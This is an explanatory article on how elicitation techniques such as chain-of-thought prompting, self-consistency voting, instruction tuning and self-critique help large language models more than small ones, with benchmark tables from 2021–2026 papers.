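# Elicitation techniques that help large AI models but not small ones

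## Elicitation, model scale and what a threshold means

In AI research, elicitation means getting a trained model to show what it can do without changing its main training run. Researchers may reword the question, let the model write out its working, give it a calculator or a web browser, collect several answers and keep the best, or add a little further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, also lists software that leads a model through rounds of revision, and groups of model copies that criticise or debate one another. The institute cares about elicitation because a tester who does it badly will underestimate what a more skilled user could get out of the same model.

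In 2021 and 2022, several research groups reported elicitation techniques that helped large language models a great deal but did not help small ones, or made them worse. To interpret these results, the reader needs to know how model size is measured and what the researchers compared.

### What a language model learns, and how researchers measure its size

Developers first train a language model on one task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. The model is a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them so that the network gives more probability to the token that came next. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, is low when the true next token got a high probability. If the network can then do arithmetic or answer exam questions, that is a by-product of predicting text in which people did so. A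 model with only this training is a base model, and any further training is post-training.

Scale covers three quantities: the number of parameters (N), the number of tokens in the training text (D), and the number of arithmetic operations in the training run (C, counted in FLOPs). *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND. GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. In model sizes from here on, M means a million parameters and B means a billion.

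Loss falls smoothly as parameters, training data or compute grow. In 2020 a team at OpenAI fitted the formula L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. By this formula, ten times the parameters cuts the loss by about 16%. Test scores improve less regularly. Zhao and colleagues point out that some abilities appear only above a certain size, and that on some tasks models with a lower loss do worse.

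### Prompts, fine-tuning and the baseline

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, perhaps with an instruction or a fixed phrase around it, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, whereas in fine-tuning the developer changes them by training the model further on a chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many different tasks, each phrased as an instruction.

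To find out what a technique is worth, researchers need a baseline, the score of the same model on the same test without the technique. The gain for a model of size N is then

G(N) = score with the technique − score without it.

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) had a 137B model evaluate polynomials after seeing four examples. It got 8.8% right when it had to answer immediately and 20.1% when the examples showed each term worked out separately, a gain of 11.3 points. No gain can exceed the model's headroom, the share of the test it gets wrong without the technique.

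The measured gain from an elicitation technique can depend heavily on the baseline prompt. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) put the sentence "Let's think step by step" before the answer, so that the model wrote out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, first. One of their tests was StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of inference. When the prompt ended with a phrase fitted to the answer format, an OpenAI model scored 12.7% without the technique and 54.8% with it, a gain of 42.1 points. When the prompt ended with "The answer is", the same model scored 54.3% without the technique and 52.3% with it, a loss of 2.0 points. The 12.7% score is far below what guessing would give on yes/no questions, presumably because the model gave answers in a form that the scoring program could not read.

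### Four shapes of gain

The interaction between technique and scale is the difference between the gains of two models, G(N₂) − G(N₁). If every model gains the same amount, the curve of G against N is flat and the difference is zero.

Papers claim that a technique helps models of all sizes equally more often than this is true. *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023) tested a method in which an AI agent writes instructions for a task to guide the reasoning of the model under test. It used Meta's Llama-2-chat models at 7B, 13B and 70B, and described the method's advantage as independent of size. The average results fit that description when the comparison is with chain-of-thought prompting, since both methods improved by around 6% with each step up in size. Plain zero-shot prompting improved by only about 2% a step, so the advantage of both methods over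 it grew with model size.

A technique can help models of every size but help larger ones more. *Ask Me Anything* (2022) turned each test item into an open-ended question, had the model answer it in three to six wordings, and used a statistical model of each wording's reliability to combine the answers. Across several model families, the gain over few-shot prompting averaged 10.2 points. It rose with model size and then levelled out, though the researchers caution that they had few models in each size group. Similarly, Google Research's *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* reports that adding solved examples to a prompt raises the scores of large models more than those of small ones.

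The curve can also start at or below zero and become positive as models get larger. The clearest early case is instruction tuning. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into twelve groups by type of task. They tuned models of five sizes (422M, 2B, 8B, 68B and 137B parameters) on all but one group, then tested them on the group left out. Tuning made performance on the unseen tasks worse at 8B and below, but much better at 68B and 137B. The scale threshold is the size at which the gain turns positive.

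The remaining possibility is that a technique helps only mid-sized models, because small ones cannot use it and large ones no longer need it. Recent work has documented gains that shrink as models grow. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2025), automatic rewording of prompts raised accuracy on a sentiment classification test by 12% for a 7B model, 5.9% for a 72B model and 1.1% for a 671B model, although the 671B model came from a different developer than the other two. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) has a cleaner series within one family, in which prompts written by GPT-4o improved Llama 3.1 by 7.88% at 8B, 5.33% at 70B and 3.95% at 405B. Neither series includes a model small enough for the gain to vanish, so it is only a conjecture that the gains from these techniques rise with size before they shrink.

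Some differences in gain cannot be plotted on such a curve. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), chain-of-thought prompting improved GPT-5-Thinking's results on a planning task but worsened those of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers do not publish these models' parameter counts, and the models differ in training as well as in size.

### Emergent techniques and their thresholds in 2022

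Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the idea of a scale threshold its standard form in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they extend the term to techniques. A technique is emergent if, compared with not using it, it doesn't help or does harm until the model is large enough. In the notation above, G(N) ≤ 0 below some size N* and G(N) > 0 from N* on.

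A gain that climbs steadily from −3 points to +3 points as models grow meets this definition as well as one that jumps. The distinction matters because the best-known dispute about emergence is over suddenness. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the sharp jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and become smooth curves under finer measures, an objection that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents alongside the 2022 definition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, has a section on whether such abilities exist at all. Coarse scoring can make a technique appear to have no effect, because a small model that scores zero both with and without it shows no gain even if it made progress that the scoring missed. Coarse scoring explains measured harm less easily, because a technique can only lower a score that starts above the floor, and the scores of the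 small instruction-tuned models did fall.

Wei, Tay and colleagues listed thirteen techniques with the smallest model on which each had been seen to work. The table shows six of them to illustrate the range. Its last column gives the next smaller model size, which comes from the original experiments for Ask Me Anything, P(True) and instruction tuning, and from the 2022 paper's list of sizes in each model family for the other three.

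| Technique | Model family | Threshold (parameters) | Training compute (FLOPs) | Next smaller size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad for 8-digit addition | LaMDA (Google) | 40M | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 17M |
| Ask Me Anything prompting | EleutherAI | 6B | 1.4 × 10²² | 1.3B |
| Calibration by P(True) | Anthropic | 52B | 2.6 × 10²³ | 12B |
| Instruction tuning | FLAN (Google) | 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ | 8B |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | 13B |
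| Explanations in the prompt | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ | 7.1B |

The scratchpad is a space in which the model writes intermediate results. To teach a model to add 29 and 57, Nye and colleagues trained it on text that works through the sum column by column, with the carries written down. Models above a critical size learned to add this way, while models trained on the bare sums failed even at 1B, the largest size in the comparison. P(True), from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), is the probability a model assigns to its own proposed answer being true. Calibration is how closely such probabilities match how often the answers are correct. The explanations in the last row are short comments after each solved example in a few-shot prompt that explain why the answer is right. *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*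 (Lampinen, 2022) found that only large models benefit from them.

The threshold rises 7,000-fold from the top of the table to the bottom. Part of that spread comes from differences in what the models had to do. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 100,000 additions before testing them on additions, whereas Lampinen's models had to make use of a few remarks in a prompt. A threshold therefore holds only for a technique applied to a particular task in a particular way. The 6B entry is doubtful because it may only record the size of the model in the headline experiment of *Ask Me Anything*. The paper reports gains at sizes from 125M to 175B, which would mean that the gain grows with size and there is no threshold in that range.

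The thresholds are also much less exact than they look. Researchers can test only models that somebody has trained, and large models are expensive, so the tested sizes lie far apart. The instruction-tuning experiment shows that the gain changes sign somewhere between 8B and 68B. For explanations in the prompt, the gap runs from 7.1B to 280B, a factor of 39. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about PaLM, a Google family that researchers usually test at 8B, 62B and 540B, with nothing known about the sizes between. Even the smallest entry, 40M, is uncertain, because elsewhere the 2022 paper gives 57M parameters for a LaMDA model with the same training compute, and the formula C ≈ 6ND agrees with 57M.

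"Size" covers several quantities that grew together. From the 8.6B LaMDA model to the 69B one, parameters rose eightfold, training text rose from 132 billion to 292 billion tokens, and compute rose about eighteenfold. Any of these increases could have turned the gain positive. P(True) has a lower threshold than instruction tuning when measured in parameters but a higher one when measured in compute, because Anthropic trained its 52B model on far more text. Post-training could also change with size. In one of the model series that Kojima and colleagues used to study scale, the three smaller models came from one generation of OpenAI's instruction-trained models and the largest from the next, which had different fine-tuning data.

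Wei and colleagues acknowledge that no single measure captures scale, and that the size at which an ability first appears is not fixed. For example, PaLM at 62B did better than chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 at 175B and LaMDA at 137B did not, perhaps because its training data was better. Several of the thresholds in the table have since come down.

The effects of scale and elicitation may not be separable. In a hypothetical example, a small model scores 20 without a technique and 15 with it, while a large model scores 40 without it and 70 with it. The score rises by 50 points from the small model without the technique to the large model with it. Scale adds 20 points when measured without the technique and 55 when measured with it. The technique lowers the small model's score by 5 points and raises the large model's by 30. The 35-point difference is an interaction that can't be attributed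 to either cause alone. The AI Security Institute cites research that equates the benefits of elicitation with five to twenty times more training compute, but an estimate of this kind applies across models only if the interaction is small.

The other open question is whether published test scores will increasingly understate what old models can do, since a score depends on the elicitation techniques available at the time. *Ask Me Anything* introduced a prompting method in October 2022 that raised the few-shot results of GPT-J, a 6B model from 2021, by an average of 41% over 20 tests without changing its parameters. If later techniques keep producing such gains, every published evaluation of an old model will understate its abilities by a growing amount. If new techniques instead work mainly on models larger than those that existed before them, as the 2022 thresholds suggest, old models' scores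 will stay roughly the same.

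## Chain-of-thought prompting across model sizes

Chain-of-thought prompting is few-shot prompting in which each solved example shows the working before the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with an example that asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the example gives only the answer, 11. In the chain-of-thought version, the example first works out that 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with a new question, which asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After the ordinary prompt, the model answered 27. After the chain-of-thought prompt, it imitated the example, worked out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly answered 9.

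A language model writes one token at a time, predicting each from the text so far, including its own output. For example, once it has written that 3 apples are left, it can use the 3 in the next step. Problems with more steps also get more tokens, and so more computation. A model that must answer immediately has to do all the steps before the first token of its answer.

### The 2022 experiment

The researchers wrote eight examples by hand and used them for four of their five sets of arithmetic word problems. For the fifth set, AQuA, which has multiple-choice algebra questions, they took four examples with solutions from its training data. The baseline prompt had the same examples and answers but left out the reasoning steps.

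The researchers tested five model families without fine-tuning any of the models. Three families came in several sizes: LaMDA, PaLM and instruction-tuned GPT-3, though the researchers had to presume the GPT-3 sizes. The other two were UL2, a 20B model from Google, and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, for which they give no size. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so a model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt.

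The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that mostly take several steps. The gain is in percentage points.

| Model | Size | Without chain of thought (%) | With chain of thought (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420M | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2B | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
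| GPT-3 | 350M | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3B | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7B | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| PaLM | 8B | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62B | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540B | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| UL2 | 20B | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |

On GSM8K, all seven models with 8B parameters or fewer scored lower with chain-of-thought prompting, and all the larger models scored higher. Size alone did little to raise scores. Without chain of thought, PaLM 540B scored only 13 points higher than PaLM 8B, despite having 67 times as many parameters. With chain of thought, the difference was almost 53 points.

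The losses look small because the small models got few answers right to begin with. LaMDA 420M lost most of the few it had. The losses were much larger on tests where guessing earns points. The same model fell from 46.4% to 24.9% on StrategyQA's yes/no questions, and from 23.5% to 8.3% on AQuA, which has five options per question. Both of the lower scores are below chance, which again suggests unusable answers. Wei and colleagues noticed that small models often repeated themselves or rambled without reaching a final answer, so some of the measured harm comes from unfinished answers. They also found the small models' reasoning fluent but illogical.

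### Why there is no single threshold

In their main text, Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models of around 100B parameters. In an appendix, they made the weaker claim that it hurts most models under 10B. Their tables contain many exceptions to both claims. The following table shows the gains of the three PaLM models on seven other tests, in percentage points.

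| Test | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (word problems with several operations) | +11.6 | +66.4 | +52.5 |
| Sports Understanding (is a sentence about sport plausible?) | +20.1 | +21.5 | +14.9 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice everyday knowledge) | +5.1 | +2.7 | +1.8 |
| Date Understanding (work out a date from a description) | +0.2 | +14.9 | +16.3 |
| StrategyQA | −2.1 | +5.0 | +9.2 |
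| SVAMP (word problems with varied structure) | +1.7 | −1.5 | +9.6 |
| AQuA | +2.4 | −3.2 | +10.6 |

Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 8B's accuracy from 4.2% to 15.8% on MultiArith and from 55.1% to 75.2% on Sports Understanding. The model improved on eight of the ten arithmetic and commonsense tests, and GSM8K was one of the two exceptions. With the same prompts, the 8.6B LaMDA model got worse on seven of the ten. Parameter count can't explain this difference, but training data might, since PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, about six times as many as the LaMDA model.

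Chain-of-thought prompting raised the accuracy of UL2 (20B parameters) from 34.2% to 51.4% on CommonsenseQA but lowered it from 59.0% to 53.3% on StrategyQA. It also lowered the accuracy of some very large models. GPT-3 (175B) fell from 79.5% to 73.5% on CommonsenseQA, and LaMDA (137B) fell from 25.5% to 20.6% on AQuA.

On SVAMP and AQuA, PaLM's gain is positive at 8B, negative at 62B and positive again at 540B, so PaLM has no threshold N* on these two tests. Some of these sign changes may be noise, because the differences are only a few points and the researchers ran PaLM with a single ordering of the examples.

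The gain from chain-of-thought prompting can also shrink again at the largest model sizes. On MultiArith it was larger at 62B than at 540B, because the 540B model already scored 42.2% without chain-of-thought prompting, against 7.3% for the 62B model, and had less room to improve.

The threshold also depends on how many steps a problem takes. One artificial test varies only the number of steps, asking the model to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". All the examples in the prompt used two-word names. With chain of thought, PaLM at 8B, 62B and 540B got more than 18%, 85% and 99% of two-word names right. The scores were 0.0%, 59.6% and 94.8% on three-word names, and 0.2%, 13.4% and 63.0% on four-word names. Without chain of thought, every PaLM model scored zero on the longer names. The 8B model therefore gained on two-word names but had practically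 no gain on longer ones.

"About 100B" is best read as a rough summary of where the gains on hard arithmetic became large in the models of 2022.

### What the ablations rule out

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to test whether that part matters. Wei and colleagues tried three altered versions of the chain of thought on LaMDA 137B and PaLM 540B. These are the LaMDA results in per cent correct, including those on MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier word problems.

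| Prompt | GSM8K | ASDiv (simpler word problems) | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard few-shot | 6.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Chain of thought | 14.3 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Equation only | 5.4 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots only | 6.4 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Reasoning after the answer | 6.1 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

In the dots-only version, the model wrote one dot for each character in the equation that solves the problem, then answered. The dots didn't help, which suggests that the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting doesn't come simply from the extra computation that goes with extra tokens. The comparison isn't perfect, because a chain of several sentences usually has more tokens than one equation has characters.

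Another possibility is that worked examples remind a model of relevant knowledge from its training. An experiment tested this by putting the reasoning after the answer. These examples contain the same knowledge, but the model can't use its own reasoning to reach an answer it has already given. Scores stayed close to the baseline on all three tests, so the steps have to come first to help. On joining last letters, ordinary chain of thought scored 77.5% and reasoning after the answer scored 0.0%.

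On ASDiv, prompting for only an equation worked almost as well as prompting for a full chain, so the words add little on short problems. On GSM8K, it worked no better than the standard prompt. The researchers think GSM8K questions are too complicated to turn directly into an equation. In their example, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in his first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20, and the question asks for his total. Asked for only an equation, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. It took 25% of the minutes instead of the points and also got the arithmetic wrong, since the equation happens to equal 9, the right answer. With a full chain, the model worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, and added the two scores to get 9.

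Wei and colleagues ran the ablations only on these two large models, so the results provide no evidence about small ones. They also tested how much the wording of the chains matters. When two other members of the team wrote the reasoning for the same eight examples, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K instead of 14.3%. With a terse style, it scored 11.1%, still well above the baseline.

Other tasks were more sensitive to who wrote the prompt. On a test of tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, the three writers' prompts scored 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4%, compared with about 50% for the standard prompt. In a side experiment on reversing a list of five items, two of the researchers couldn't write a chain of thought that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. So a measured gain of zero may mean only that nobody had yet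 found the right prompt.

### Zero-shot chain of thought

The "Let's think step by step" method of Kojima and colleagues calls the model twice. In the first call, the model continues from that sentence and writes out its reasoning. The second call adds this reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to the prompt, and the model completes the phrase with its answer.

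The researchers ran this across model sizes on two tests. The accuracies below are in per cent and the gains in points.

| Model and test | Size | Zero-shot | Zero-shot chain of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without instruction tuning, MultiArith | 0.3B | 2.0 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| | 1.3B | 1.3 | 2.2 | +0.9 |
| | 6.7B | 1.5 | 2.3 | +0.8 |
| | 175B | 3.3 | 19.0 | +15.7 |
| PaLM, GSM8K | 8B | 2.1 | 2.4 | +0.3 |
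| | 62B | 7.0 | 10.5 | +3.5 |
| | 540B | 12.5 | 43.0 | +30.5 |

Below 10B parameters, the added sentence has practically no effect. Five other models of 1.5B to 13B showed similarly little effect on MultiArith. Four scored slightly lower with the sentence, and one, an 11B model, scored 0.4 points higher.

The sentence produced large gains only at a larger model size than the few-shot version did. PaLM 62B gained 20.3 points on GSM8K from eight worked examples but only 3.5 from the sentence. At 540B, the gains were much closer, at 39.0 and 30.5 points. The examples plausibly help with something a 62B model couldn't yet do from an instruction, such as keeping to a useful format for its reasoning.

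Kojima and colleagues also tested two generations of OpenAI's largest instruction-tuned model, which they list as the same size. Zero-shot chain of thought raised the older one's score on MultiArith from 8.0% to 47.8% and the newer one's from 17.7% to 78.7%. With eight worked examples, the older model scored 36.8% and the newer one 93.0%. The two generations differ in their fine-tuning data, so a change in post-training was enough to make the gain much larger without a larger model size. In the GSM8K table above, the GPT-3 rows up to 6.7B come from the older generation and the 175B row from the newer one, so part of the jump from −1.6 to +31.3 is probably due to training and not to size.

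The choice of sentence also made a large difference. The newer model scored 57.5% on MultiArith when the sentence added to the prompt was "Let's think", and 15.5% when it was "Abrakadabra!", slightly less than with no added sentence. On CommonsenseQA, step-by-step reasoning lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model sometimes concluded that several options were possible and didn't choose one.

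### Voting over several chains

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced greedy decoding with a vote. The software samples 40 chains of thought for the same question, choosing each token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities (with some adjustments), so that the chains differ. It then discards the reasoning and takes the most common final answer:

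answer = the value a for which the number of chains ending in a is greatest.

The method relies on the fact that correct solutions to a problem end in the same number even when their steps differ, while mistakes usually lead to different numbers.

The baseline is ordinary chain of thought with greedy decoding, so the technique's gain is in addition to any gain from the reasoning itself.

| Model | GSM8K, one chain | GSM8K, vote | Gain | MultiArith, one chain | MultiArith, vote | Gain |
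|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | +3.2 | 10.7 | 15.0 | +4.3 |
| LaMDA 137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | +10.6 | 51.8 | 75.7 | +23.9 |
| PaLM 540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | +17.9 | 94.7 | 99.3 | +4.6 |

The gain from voting grew with model size on GSM8K, but on MultiArith it was largest for the middle-sized model. PaLM already got 94.7% of MultiArith right with a single chain, so voting could add at most 5.3 points, and it added 4.6. The three models come from different families, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of size. Within the LaMDA family, however, Wang and colleagues found that voting helped at every size, though it helped smaller models less.

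Taking a majority vote over several chains of thought can't help if too few of them reach the right answer. On four-word names in the last-letter test, UL2 scored 0.0% with either one chain or 40, and LaMDA stayed at 8.2%. PaLM rose 5 points from 65.8%.

Voting also made chain of thought helpful on some tests where it had hurt a very large model. On e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM at 540B scored 85.8% with a standard prompt, 81.0% with chain of thought and 88.4% with chain of thought plus voting. Whether chain of thought helps therefore depends on how the software picks the answer, as well as on the model and the task. Voting takes up to 40 times as much computation per question, though Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 chains gave most of the benefit.

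Their results also suggest how much published baselines can vary. Using the same examples as Wei and colleagues, they reported 17.1% for LaMDA 137B on GSM8K with a single chain of thought, compared with 14.3% in the earlier paper. The 2.8-point difference is larger than the gain Wei and colleagues found at 68B.

### The gain after models learn to reason unprompted

In 2022, models normally answered straight away unless the prompt led them to do otherwise. Developers have since trained models to reason step by step. According to *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they first fine-tuned models on worked solutions, but this was limited by how many good solutions were available. They then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempt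 that end in a correct answer more likely. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applies reinforcement learning directly to base models of up to a trillion parameters, with no worked solutions to imitate.

Models now often write out their working without being prompted to. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) describes this in instruction-tuned models generally, whose training data contains many step-by-step solutions. In its example, Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, received only the text of a problem and produced a complete step-by-step solution with the right answer.

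A little algebra shows what this does to the measured gain. Let A be a model's accuracy when it answers at once, R its accuracy when it reasons first, and p the share of questions on which it reasons without being told to. Suppose that the prompt makes it reason on every question, and that A and R are the same for all questions. The score with the prompt is R, and the score without it is pR + (1 − p)A. The gain from the prompt is then

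G = R − pR − (1 − p)A = (1 − p)(R − A).

When p is zero, as with the bare-answer baselines of 2022, the gain from the prompt equals the whole benefit of reasoning, R − A. As training brings p close to 1, the gain approaches zero, however large that benefit is. Reasoning may therefore still help a model that gains little from the sentence "Let's think step by step."

Recent measurements fit this account. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three instruction-tuned models: Qwen-2.5 at 7B and 32B, and Llama-3.1 at 8B. Chain of thought added between 54 and 68 points on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. The gap is so wide that the baseline presumably kept the models from writing out their working, so the figure estimates R − A and not what a user would gain by adding a sentence to an ordinary question. It is also a large change from 2022, when chain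 of thought lowered the GSM8K scores of both LaMDA and PaLM at 8B.

On two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science), the same three models gained between 0.0 and 4.6 points. The proposed explanation is that arithmetic needs more sequential steps than the network can carry out in the single pass that produces one token, whereas these questions mostly need recall. The mathematical proof behind this explanation holds only for astronomically long prompts. The near-zero gains are also weak evidence for it, as the paper acknowledges, because the models may have seen the test questions during training. Some ARC-Challenge baselines were also as high as 95%, which left little room for improvement.

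The worked examples have also stopped helping. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that adding them to the prompt didn't improve the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5 models beyond what a zero-shot chain-of-thought instruction achieved. In 2022, eight examples had beaten the instruction on GSM8K by 8.0 points for OpenAI's largest model (48.7% against 40.7%) and by 13.9 points for PaLM 540B. The newer models mostly ignored the examples and followed the instruction. Better examples, built from the answers of stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1, didn't help either.

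The evidence is less settled for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which write a long chain of thought before every answer. DeepSeek's researchers suspected that worked examples might make such models worse. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found instead that examples improve reasoning models and reduce overthinking, or needlessly long reasoning. The planning study mentioned earlier found that a chain-of-thought prompt helped some models and hurt others.

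If p is already close to 1, the formula implies that the prompt can add almost nothing by starting the reasoning. Any remaining effect must come from making the reasoning the model would have done anyway longer, shorter or otherwise different, which can help or hurt. In 2022, for example, Kojima and colleagues found that their models sometimes reached the right answer, kept reasoning and switched to a wrong one.

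## Self-critique across model sizes

Self-critique prompts a model to answer a question, look for problems in its answer, and then answer again using the criticism. Each step is a separate call to the model, though some versions combine the last two steps and others repeat them for several rounds.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022) gives an example in which the task is to summarise a story's setting. The first answer places the story in a medieval kingdom. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and the revised answer names the game, Minecraft.

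Self-critique relies on errors being easier to recognise than to avoid. Saunders and colleagues raise the doubt that a model able to see a flaw could perhaps have avoided it.

### When revising pays off

Let a be the model's accuracy on its first attempt. When it judges its answers, it flags a share d of the wrong ones (the detection rate) and a share f of the right ones (the false-alarm rate). It then rewrites the flagged answers and leaves the others alone. A rewrite turns a flagged wrong answer into a right one with probability r, the repair rate, and turns a flagged right answer into a wrong one with probability b, the breakage rate. The net gain is

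G = (1 − a)·d·r − a·f·b.

The two cases below use invented numbers. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Invented case | a | d | f | r | b | Repaired | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 10.5 | −7.0 |
| Stronger model | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.5 | +5.5 |

The weak model flags half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones, so its judgement is no better than chance. It is also bad at fixing errors. The stronger model rarely flags a right answer, and it fixes half of the errors it catches.

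Rearranging the formula gives the condition for a positive gain:

(d·r)/(f·b) > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the odds that the first answer is right. It rises steeply with accuracy, from 0.43 for the weak model to 2.3 for the stronger one and 19 for a model that gets 95% right. The stronger model's left-hand side is 6, so with the same four rates, self-critique would start to lower its score once its first-attempt accuracy passed about 86%. Self-critique can therefore start to help as models grow, then hurt again on a test that has become easy for them, unless false alarms also become rarer.

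### Critique and revision by size

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI used examples from human labellers to fine-tune each of five models to write summaries, say whether a summary had flaws, criticise it, judge whether a criticism was helpful, and refine the summary with or without a criticism. The models had different pretraining data, so the researchers ranked them by their loss on held-out fine-tuning data rather than by parameter count.

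Labellers found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the best models' summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest models'. The flaws in larger models' summaries were also harder to spot. Even so, labellers more often rated larger models' criticisms of their own summaries as helpful, so the models' ability to criticise improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise.

Refinement clearly improved the larger models' summaries but had little or no effect on the smaller models'. In this comparison, the software kept a refined summary only if the model itself scored it as less flawed than the original, which protects good summaries and so lowers b. Without that safeguard, when every model had to accept its revision, the small models were exceptionally bad at using criticism.

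The refinement results are noisy, and the trend in critique quality with scale was less consistent on artificial tasks such as six-digit addition and alphabetising. Refining a summary with the best of several criticisms worked only about as well as a baseline with a similar amount of computation, in which the model wrote eight new summaries and kept the one it scored best. The models could often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to say what was wrong, and the researchers saw no clear sign of this gap closing with scale.

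Kadavath and colleagues tested how well base models of 800M, 3B, 12B and 52B parameters judged their own answers, with no revision step. They showed each model a question with its own answer, had it choose between "True" and "False", and measured the probability it gave to "True", called P(True). Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right more often than the model's answers overall, and the difference grew with model size.

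This result bears directly on d and f. If the model flags every answer with a P(True) below 0.5, the accuracy of the answers it doesn't flag is

a(1 − f) / [a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − d)],

which is higher than a only if d is higher than f. For the two invented cases it is 30%, no better than before, and 84% instead of 70%. A widening difference suggests that larger models were getting better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. They managed this although larger models' answers were harder to judge, whatever the size of the judge.

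The 52B threshold that Wei and colleagues list for P(True) comes from comparing the true/false question with the usual multiple-choice format. The true/false version gave better-calibrated probabilities only at 52B. Self-evaluation itself improved with size on nearly every measure, so 52B isn't the size at which models begin to recognise their own errors.

The prompt and the scoring method also affect these results. Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 50% for most answers, and adding a few improved its calibration considerably. Small models got nearly every GSM8K problem wrong, so one that called all its answers false would have had an excellent error score without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (d and f in the formula would both be 1).

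### Moral self-correction

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that an ability to avoid biased answers on request appears at 22B parameters. The Anthropic team used dialogue models of eight sizes, from 810M to 175B parameters. All were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer.

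Despite the name, the model never judges and revises its answers in these experiments. The researchers added an instruction to the question before the model answered, such as a request not to rely on stereotypes. In a further condition, the model first wrote out how it might follow the instruction. Such an instruction can raise a, the quality of the first answer, but involves none of the other four terms.

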